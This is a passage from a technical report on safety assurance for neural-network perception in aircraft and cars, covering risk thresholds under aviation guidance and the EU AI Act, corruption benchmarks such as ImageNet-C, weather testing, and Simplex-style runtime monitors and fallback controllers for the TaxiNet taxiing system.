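"Minor" is at the lenient end of the scale. If the authorities judged the missing alert more serious and made the target a hundred times stricter, the permitted miss rate per image in the binomial formula would fall only from 12.4 to about 6 per cent. The test of complete approaches would grow a hundredfold, to 1.5 million signs without a miss. The difference is due entirely to the formula's independence assumption, which predicts an improvement from voting that no one has observed.

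For a catastrophic failure, the rule would require three billion flight hours without one. No test programme can supply that, and conventional aviation doesn't try to. The builders of WAAS combined measurements with threat models, and an airliner with duplicated parts gets much of its calculated safety from the claim that the duplicates won't fail together. The equivalent for a neural network would be a limit, supported by argument, on how often glare, dirt or an odd-looking sign can make it fail on a whole set of images. Pai's derivation lacks that limit, and Bruvik and colleagues lacked it for their runway points.

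### Who chooses the first number

All the figures above are derived from the 0.001 that aviation guidance assigns to a "minor" failure. The engineers had to judge that a missing alert is minor, but the guidance then determined the number. A regulator who disagreed could dispute that classification instead of the whole calculation.

The EU's AI Act, a general law that covers uses from hiring to law enforcement, has no such scale. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no values for the thresholds or the acceptable risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and says robustness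 may be achieved through measures such as "backup or fail-safe plans". The law's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes such a plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system leaves certain predetermined boundaries. These boundaries are close to a degradation threshold, but the provider has to set them.

The technical standards don't set acceptable levels of risk either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but states in its scope that it does not specify acceptable levels. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, calls for systems that can fail safely, particularly when they operate beyond their knowledge limits, but leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

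There is a reasonable case for this. No single rate could suit both a recruitment tool and a controller in a power station, and a wrongly rejected job applicant doesn't translate into failures per hour. Aviation could build its scale because it deals with one kind of machine and counts its accidents carefully. But the arrangement lets a company propose its own threshold, and the company benefits from a lenient one. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the duty in the Commission's original draft, to reduce risks as far as possible, was so vague that it might encourage companies to fudge where they draw the line. The final law answers part of this objection by limiting the duty to what is "technically feasible" and adding the test of acceptability, but it still gives providers no method for getting from "acceptable" to a figure like 0.0002.

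Providers also have more time than the law first gave them. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the law to move the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation attributes the change to delays, including late standards.

The first of those standards, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. The risk management standard,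 which matters more for thresholds, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists its planned publication date as 30 March 2027, eight months before the first deadline.

### Aviation's own rules for machine learning

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is preparing the details. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first element of a two-stage proposal (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). By September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

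EASA also publishes guidance that classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. An alert about a sign would probably fall under Level 1, assistance to a human user, and automatic braking under Level 2, in which the system acts under human oversight. A version released for comment in June 2026 extends the guidance to Level 3, in which people may have little or no part in the operation as it happens. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how their evidence connects to the safety assessment and how they will detect declining performance after deployment.

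Pai set out to answer the first of these. He found that EASA's 2024 guidance did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety objective. Parts of his work have gone to the industry committees writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by those committees, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, seven years after they began.

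## Image recognition tested on deliberately spoiled pictures

Pai's calculation leaves out damaged and abnormal images. Engineers deliberately spoil pictures by measured amounts and count how many more mistakes a network makes as the pictures get worse.

### Building the test

Suppose an engineer worries about one failure mode, that a car's camera will miss pedestrians in fog. She needs a scale of severity, say from 0 for clear air to 5 for fog in which a person can hardly see the road. She adds each level of fog to pictures that people have labelled, so she knows the right answers, and runs the detector on every version. Because the same street appears with and without fog, any extra misses must come from the fog. She also runs an older detector on the same pictures, which helps her tell whether a miss rate of, say, 20 per cent means that the detector is poor or that nobody could see much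 in those pictures.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern for such tests with ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage, or corruptions, to test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital effects such as heavy compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every test picture has 75 spoiled versions. The fog program generates a different fog pattern for each picture because real fog varies even at the same density.

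The score compares a network $f$ with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures the network puts in the wrong category. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

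A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, so a second measure counts only the decline from clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c}^f - E_{clean}^f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c}^{AlexNet} - E_{clean}^{AlexNet})}$$

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44 per cent of clean pictures and 80 per cent of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 24 and 61 per cent. The newer network's corruption error is 61/80, or 76 per cent, but its relative corruption error is 37/36, or 103 per cent. It makes fewer mistakes on foggy pictures than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more.

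Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed since AlexNet. The relative measure describes how gracefully a network degrades, but absolute error matters more for a safety limit, because a detector that already misses many pedestrians in sunshine can get only slightly worse in fog and still be unsafe.

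### Training on the test

Scores have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better) for its general-purpose vision model, against 22.7 to 40.0 for other recent models in the same comparison.

Part of that progress may come from familiarity with the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on their corruptions and supplied four extra ones for tuning. But current models learn from huge collections of web images, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that these already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A developer can therefore train on the test's corruptions without meaning to.

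Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are too strange to be common online, such as pictures rebuilt from tiles of other pictures. Training one model on these six distortions raised its accuracy on pictures partly covered with stickers from 25 to 67 per cent, while its accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 99 per cent. But familiarity doesn't fully explain high scores, because the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants even on distortions that the models had probably never seen.

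Training on fog is sensible if the product has to work in fog. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) trained a steering network further on artificially spoiled images, which improved its performance in real conditions such as rain and glare without making it worse in normal ones. But the same corruptions would then be poor evidence about conditions the network wasn't trained on. *RESBev* (2026), which presents a method for making driving perception more robust, includes fog and lost frames in training, and its tests add five corruptions that were absent from training, including snow and a crashed camera.

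### Real weather, and what an average hides

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on photographs taken in real rather than simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their main measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and reports fewer that aren't there. At night, the detectors lost between 50 and 63 per cent of their clear-weather score. The table gives the losses of YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five.

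| Condition | Average of four classes | People | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Rain | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Snow | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| Night | 54% | 35% | 78% |

The unchanged overall average for fog is misleading. Average precision for people fell from 0.64 to 0.57, but the score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, which raised the overall average. The foggy pictures contained only 23 buses.

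At its reported settings, the same detector found 55 per cent of the labelled people in clear daylight, 45 per cent in fog and 36 per cent at night. Yet both by day and at night, about three quarters of the people it reported were real, and its confidence scores matched its accuracy slightly better at night. Because a missed person has no confidence score, monitoring only those scores could fail to reveal the drop in the share of people found.

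These figures overstate the danger for a commercial vehicle, because its makers would train the system in all weathers and could add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The clear and bad-weather pictures also come from different places and cameras, so weather can't account for the whole difference in results.

Averaging over kinds of damage causes the same problem. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested small networks on a later benchmark with 12 corruptions and found a mean accuracy of about 42 per cent at the highest severity, but only about 16 per cent for bit errors, which garble the image data. One remedy is to report the worst result as well. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of 49 corruption types for models that answer questions about pictures, ranks models by mCE but judges the risk of deploying them by the worst drop in performance and the rate of severe failures.

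### Reading a threshold off the curve

A degradation threshold needs the whole curve. Suppose the engineer's fog test gives these results:

| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 45% |

If the limit is 10 per cent of pedestrians missed, a figure she might derive from a safety target as Pai did, the car may operate up to level 3. The average miss rate over levels 1 to 5, which is 16 per cent, would not have helped her find that level, because a detector that misses 16 per cent of pedestrians at every level has the same average but never meets the limit.

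The car must also estimate the fog level. If its estimate can be one level too low, a reading of 3 may mean level 4, where the detector misses 20 per cent. The highest permitted reading is therefore 2, because the true level is then at most 3. As a result, the car does not drive in fog it correctly reads as level 3, even though it would have met the limit there.

The 9 per cent is an estimate. If it comes from 27 misses among 300 pedestrians, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 13 per cent. She would need about 2,200 independent pedestrians, with the same share of misses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10 per cent. With only 300, level 2 would be the safer limit even if the car had a perfect fog sensor.

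Expecting every estimate to be within one level of the true value may also be unrealistic. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 camera faults at five severities to ten driving clips and had a network estimate the camera's condition from the pictures. Over all clips, the correlation between the estimate and the true value was only 0.34. The estimates tracked underexposure and motion blur fairly well and fog moderately, but they hardly changed as the picture went further out of focus. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report that their camera-based weather estimators couldn't single out fog. The estimator therefore needs its own benchmark, which should measure how many levels too low its estimates are.

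### Artificial fog and real fog

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests whether performance on clear pictures with damage added by software, such as artificial fog, predicts performance in real bad weather. The study used networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared their scores on artificial damage with their scores on real bad-weather photographs. The average score over all artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with scores in the real conditions. The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

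Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That seems fair for the average, but setting a threshold requires knowing real error rates as well as how models rank. Even if the correlation were perfect, every detector could miss twice as many people in real fog as in artificial fog, and the limit at level 3 would then be wrong for all of them.

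Benchmark builders can make the damage more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, sets its rain and snow severities so that certain measurable features of the pictures stay within the range seen in real bad weather. Matching these features doesn't guarantee that models fail on artificial pictures as they do on real ones. The better safeguard is to photograph real fog at two or three levels and see whether the miss rates fall on the curve measured with artificial fog. If they do, artificial pictures can fill in the levels that are hard to photograph.

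Tests on pictures alone also can't show what happens when the car acts on a mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 kinds of camera and lidar damage, first on recordings and then in a real Volkswagen on a public street with a 30 km/h limit, feeding spoiled data to the driving software as the car moved. Some camera damage that had looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while some that had looked severe had little visible effect on driving. A steering error doesn't change the next picture in a recording, but on the road it moves the car, so the next picture shows the street from a worse position and the errors can build up.

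### More false alarms, fewer missed pedestrians

An object detector gives every possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose lowering that threshold when a car's pictures get worse. The car would then report pedestrians more readily, and wouldn't have to stop at once.

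They treat a missed pedestrian as the critical error. The car can hit an unprotected person, whereas braking for a pedestrian who isn't there risks a rear-end collision, in which the bodywork protects the people inside. A miss is also harder to catch, because another sensor can check a pedestrian the detector reports, but nothing prompts a check when it misses one.

To estimate quality, their system calculates 12 properties of the whole picture, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A normalizing flow, a small neural network that learns how common each combination of values is in the training pictures, turns them into a single number $L$. A low $L$ means that the detector has seen few pictures of this quality, so "good" here means familiar. The confidence threshold for picture $x$ is then

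$$t(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(0.15\,(L(x) - 33)\big)$$

with a maximum of 0.7. A picture with $L$ = 36 or more gets the full 0.7. At $L$ = 33 the threshold is 0.5, and at $L$ = 23 it is about 0.05, so the detector reports almost anything that might be a person.

| | Pedestrians found, fixed threshold | Pedestrians found, adjusted | Correct reports, fixed threshold | Correct reports, adjusted |
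|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

The figures are averages per picture. With YOLOv11, the system found more of the pedestrians in 377 pictures, and the share of correct reports fell in 25. That is a small loss for the gain, but the detector still misses more than half of the pedestrians in an average picture. The scheme also has no minimum picture quality below which it stops operating. Kees and colleagues note that with a completely ruined picture, the system would always report a pedestrian and the car would never drive. Specifying a quality at which the car must stop would be clearer.

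It is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring quality. The fixed threshold of 0.7 is strict, and the value 33 lies near the median for the training pictures, so the system lowers the threshold for more than half of ordinary pictures too. A fairer comparison would use a lower fixed threshold that produces the same share of false reports as the system does.

Taylor and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They counted each missed object as $\lambda$ false alarms and found that, by this count, separate thresholds for each kind of weather produced between 0.98 and 1.03 times as many errors as a single threshold. Thresholds set for each picture from its pixels also failed their tests. They had more success judging each possible object separately and keeping it if the probability that it is real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ = 9, the system keeps anything at least 10 per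 cent likely to be real. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Taylor and colleagues give a miss the same weight in all weathers, while Kees and colleagues want to be more cautious when the picture is bad.

Separate thresholds do help if the aim is a fixed limit on misses in every condition. For $n$ labelled pictures from one kind of weather, Taylor and colleagues choose the highest confidence threshold that satisfies

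$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average share of objects missed in those pictures and $\alpha$ is the limit. The extra term allows for small samples. With 100 pictures and a limit of 20 per cent, the measured share must be at most 19.2 per cent. The guarantee holds on average, and only if the pictures in use resemble the labelled ones.

With a threshold that kept misses within the 20 per cent limit on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Night-time thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. No car could brake for all of those, so later software would have to discard most of them without discarding real people. Lowering the threshold further could not eliminate the misses, because the detector never found 11 to 18 per cent of the objects at any setting.

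### Failures missing from the list

Like a failure mode and effects analysis, a benchmark covers only the problems its designers thought of. Researchers keep adding to the list. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C and two successors that add 10 and 12 corruptions. But a model's success on the listed corruptions is a weak guide to how it will handle others. *CrowdCC* ranked models under each of its corruptions and compared the rankings in pairs. Only 8 of the 253 pairs had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

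The quality estimate of Kees and colleagues partly avoids this problem because the normalizing flow is trained only on ordinary pictures and needs no damaged ones. They tested it on darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter, and $L$ decreased in all six cases, although they used only five pictures. A version that used features from a standard recognition network instead of the 12 properties detected none of the six reliably.

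However, those 12 properties describe the picture as a whole. A pedestrian in a carnival costume on a bright day hardly changes the brightness or sharpness, so $L$ would stay high even if the detector had never seen anything like the costume. Catching that case requires a monitor that recognises unfamiliar content. The engineer can also add costumes to the benchmark, once somebody has thought of them or a car has failed to detect a person wearing one.

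## A neural network steering an aircraft on the ground: handing over to a simpler controller

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. Boeing built it for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Unlike Pai's sign detector, which only backs up the pilots, TaxiNet can send the aircraft towards the grass if it makes a mistake. Another team in the programme, from Collins Aerospace and three partners, therefore built a safeguard that slows or stops the aircraft while there is still enough runway to do so. Both projects date from around 2020, and researchers still use the taxiing task and the design behind the safeguard.

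### Shadows on the runway

The network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A short hand-written program turns these two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

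Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran the system more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, at random times of day and in random weather. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The researchers then repeated the failed runs, giving the steering program the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs succeeded, so the steering program had not caused the failures.

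The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off where a second runway crossed the first and hid the markings. But at 2 p.m. it did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the image shortly after noon on clear days. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. A benchmark that covered only fog, rain and darkness would have missed this failure mode.

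Retraining on more varied pictures helped a great deal. The better of two retrained versions met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs, but it still left the runway in 0.6 per cent and couldn't handle the crossing.

### A simple controller in reserve

The safeguard follows a design called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A Simplex system has two controllers. One performs well but is unverified, and the other is simple enough to verify. A decision module hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

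The last condition matters most, because braking may not keep an aircraft on the runway once it is 1 metre from the edge and heading for the grass. The engineers need to know the recoverable region, which is the set of positions, headings and speeds from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to find the states from which a simple controller can keep a machine safe. For a simple machine, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. If the controller always makes this quantity fall, a machine that starts in a region where the quantity is below a fixed value can't leave that region. Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the machine could reach from its present one, which may take more computing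 power than an onboard computer has. For a small rover, the team used a simpler safety envelope, which can limit speed and the distance to obstacles.

The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the network. In the Collins design, the fallback was the brakes, whereas carmakers often rely on a human driver. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation of the design, describes three commands: normal, slow and halt. Four monitors supply the information for choosing among them.

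| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to track sideways movement | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less certain; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When the first two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera picture resembles the training data | Allows recovery after a slow or halt command |

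The order makes sense because the errors grow at different rates. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second causes a GPS position error of 1 metre after 20 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared causes an inertial position error of 1 metre after 10 seconds and 4 metres after 20, because the position error grows with the square of time. The inertial monitor is therefore useful mainly for bringing the aircraft to a stop.

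If conventional software can find the centreline, the best reason for still using a neural network is that steering requires more precision than monitoring. The network has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, whereas a monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to leave a much wider runway. Cofer notes that engineers may not be able to define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, but it would be much harder for a car that has to recognise pedestrians, because no simple program does that reliably. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to extend the design to perception by letting the learned and safety-checked parts cooperate.

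The monitors can also fail under the same conditions as the network. A crossing that hides the painted lines from TaxiNet also hides them from the computer-vision monitor, and a hard-edged shadow might cause errors in both. GPS and inertial measurements don't depend on the camera, so they protect against these shared failures better than a second vision program would.

### Where the handover has to happen

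An illustrative calculation shows how early the decision module must act. An aircraft taxies at 10 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the runway's direction, so it drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. After the command to halt, 1 second passes before the brakes work. The aircraft then takes 5 seconds to stop, with constant heading and a constant deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The sideways distance it covers is

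$$m = \sin\theta\left(v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the heading error, $t_d$ is the delay and the bracket is the same stopping-distance formula as for the warehouse cart. The aircraft travels 10 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking. Multiplying the total by the sine of 5 degrees gives 3.05 metres.

If the aircraft's centre can be 10 metres from the centreline before a wheel leaves the pavement, the module has to command a halt by the time the aircraft's centre is about 7 metres out. If the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by 1 metre, the boundary moves in to 6 metres. The boundary varies with the situation because the margin grows with the heading error and, during braking, with the square of the speed.

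At that speed and angle, this fallback can't enforce Boeing's 1.5-metre limit or the 2-metre limit that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) used in a similar taxiing study. Even if the aircraft is on the centreline when it receives the command to halt, it would stop 3 metres away. Braking alone can keep the aircraft from crossing the edge of the runway, but keeping it within a tight limit around the centreline requires a fallback that also steers.

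The slow command is a degraded mode that reduces the margin the aircraft needs. At 5 metres per second, with the same angle, delay and brakes, it needs only 0.98 metres. Cofer says slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, which avoids some unnecessary stops. A stationary aircraft is itself a hazard if another is about to land. But slowing has to begin early. If the drift continues while the aircraft slows to half speed and then, after another delay, brakes to a halt, it moves 3.5 metres sideways, compared with 3.05 if it brakes straight to a halt.

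These figures assume that the heading stays constant, but a faulty network could keep turning the aircraft towards the edge until the brakes take over. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which tests a safety filter on a simulated taxiing aircraft, assumes a speed of 5 metres per second, 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and a steering limit of 12 degrees. Such an aircraft can turn about 12 degrees in a second. If the network steers towards the edge at that limit during the one-second delay, the margin needed at 5 metres per second rises from 0.98 to about 2.8 metres.

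*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, builds this pessimism into its rule. Its decision module checks the state $s$ once every $\Delta$ seconds and switches to the safe controller if

$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{safe}$$

The left side is the set of all states the robot could reach within two checking periods, where the asterisk means under any commands. $\phi_{safe}$ is the set of states the robot must never leave. The rule does not depend on how the network works, so it holds even if the network's behaviour is arbitrary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a less cautious rule, which predicts only the next state from the command the fast controller has given. This restricts the controller less but relies on the prediction being correct.

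Caution has a drawback here, as it does in satellite navigation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the advanced controller's freedom depends on how closely the certified recoverable region matches the true one. If the certified region is much smaller, the module intervenes when it doesn't need to. Their system builds the regions during operation to suit the context and can switch between several safe controllers. It kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults.

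### Handing control back

The module also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it used the same boundary for taking control and giving it back, the fallback would bring the aircraft just inside the boundary, and the network, with the same shadow in its image, would steer it out again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if engineers don't handle the switching properly.

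SOTER avoids this with a second, stricter set of states, $\phi_{safer}$, and returns control to the neural network only when the robot is inside it. In the taxiing example, that might mean less than 1 metre from the centreline and less than 1 degree of heading error. The margin at 10 metres per second would then be only 0.6 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* adds a minimum time under the safe controller, long enough for the system to settle before the module switches back.

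Position and time are not enough to justify returning control to TaxiNet, because an aircraft standing still near the centreline meets both conditions even if the shadow that misled the network is still in view. This is why the Collins design uses the confidence monitor at this stage. Using it here also makes its mistakes less serious. A false alarm keeps a slowed or halted aircraft waiting instead of stopping one that is taxiing safely, and if the monitor fails to flag an unfamiliar image, the position monitors can intervene again.

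### The demonstration and later work

The Collins team tested the safeguard with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation doesn't report how many runs, missed interventions or unnecessary stops there were. The demonstration shows that the safeguard can handle a defect the team chose, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate like the one Pai derived.

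The team next worked on collision avoidance in the air. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the team's paper on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with the same kind of protection.

The taxiing task has since become a standard exercise for proving properties of vision networks. Nobody can check every possible picture, so researchers train a second network to generate pictures from a few numbers. In a benchmark at *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), two numbers describe the aircraft's state and two more represent the remaining variation in the picture. A verification program therefore has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a generated view of the runway,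 with a small version of the network called TinyTaxiNet.

A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never draws the aircraft's shadow, the proof does not cover images where the shadow is visible, such as those taken on clear afternoons. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) therefore uses a safeguard that runs during operation and allows for errors in the network's estimates. Its taxiing tests also took place in simulation.

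### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

The confidence monitor has to assess each picture as it arrives, which is a different task from detecting a slow change across many inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods.

The simplest monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each category a probability $p_k$, and the monitor rejects the picture if the highest probability is below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. The original TaxiNet doesn't produce these probabilities because it outputs a distance and an angle.

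A second method looks inside the network. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and pictures that look alike to the network have similar features. Engineers record the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the training pictures. For a new picture with features $z$, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

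With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With many features, it also accounts for which ones normally rise and fall together, so a picture with an unusual combination of values can be far from the training data even if each value is ordinary.

The third method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on pictures of runways. It should then rebuild runways well and other scenes badly, so the monitor measures the difference between the original picture $x$ and the rebuilt picture $\hat{x}$, for example as $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. The monitor can miss unfamiliar pictures that are easy to rebuild, such as a mostly plain grey picture of a runway hidden by thick fog.

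Researchers often compare such monitors by their false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, which is the share of familiar inputs a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The result depends heavily on how unfamiliar the test inputs are, so a monitor that does very well on pictures of kitchens may be useless for wet tarmac. Suppose the scores of familiar pictures follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of unfamiliar pictures have the same spread. The false-positive rate is 0.04 per cent if the unfamiliar pictures are kitchens with a mean score of 5, but 74 per cent if they are slightly unusual runways with a mean score of 1.

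Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is high for a camera. At ten pictures a second, there would be a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the system would have to wait for several alarms close together before acting.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is useful only if it helps to catch wrong outputs, and unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs don't always occur together. Dario and colleagues tested this with a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One of their monitors measures each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It rejects a picture if any value is unusual for the training data. The percentages below follow from their results at fixed thresholds.

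| Test pictures | Network wrong | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Slightly out of focus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Badly out of focus | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% |

The monitor reacts strongly to severe damage and much less to slight blur or fog, but within each row it rejects correct results about as often as wrong ones. Pictures with light noise were unfamiliar, yet the network was still right about 68 per cent of them, and the monitor rejected almost all of those. The network also made mistakes on ordinary pictures, and the monitor accepted four-fifths of them.

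Defenders of rejecting unfamiliar pictures call it a precaution, since nobody has good evidence that the network works on them. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable because damaged pictures are rare. That is reasonable for heavy noise, where the network was wrong 82 per cent of the time. It is less convincing for fog, because fog can cover an airport all morning and the network was still right on about 71 per cent of pictures in heavy fog.

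They also recommend combining this monitor with others that look for signs of actual errors. One of these compares the network's internal features with those from detections known to be correct. It was the better monitor on ordinary pictures, where it rejected 20 per cent of the wrong results but only 8 per cent of the correct ones. In heavy noise, it rejected 6 per cent of the wrong results and 46 per cent of the correct ones, probably because it examines the features of detected runways and has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway completely.

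A third monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the approved range. Together the three caught 48 per cent of the mistakes on ordinary pictures, more than twice what any of them caught alone, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. For now, the stronger protection in a design like the Collins one comes from measuring the aircraft's position independently.

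### Weakening the specification

A simple controller can also encounter conditions that its designers assumed would not occur. Engineers sometimes generate such controllers automatically from a formal specification, which lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees about the system's behaviour. The method proves that the controller meets every guarantee as long as the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies to any of the guarantees, even those the controller could still have met.

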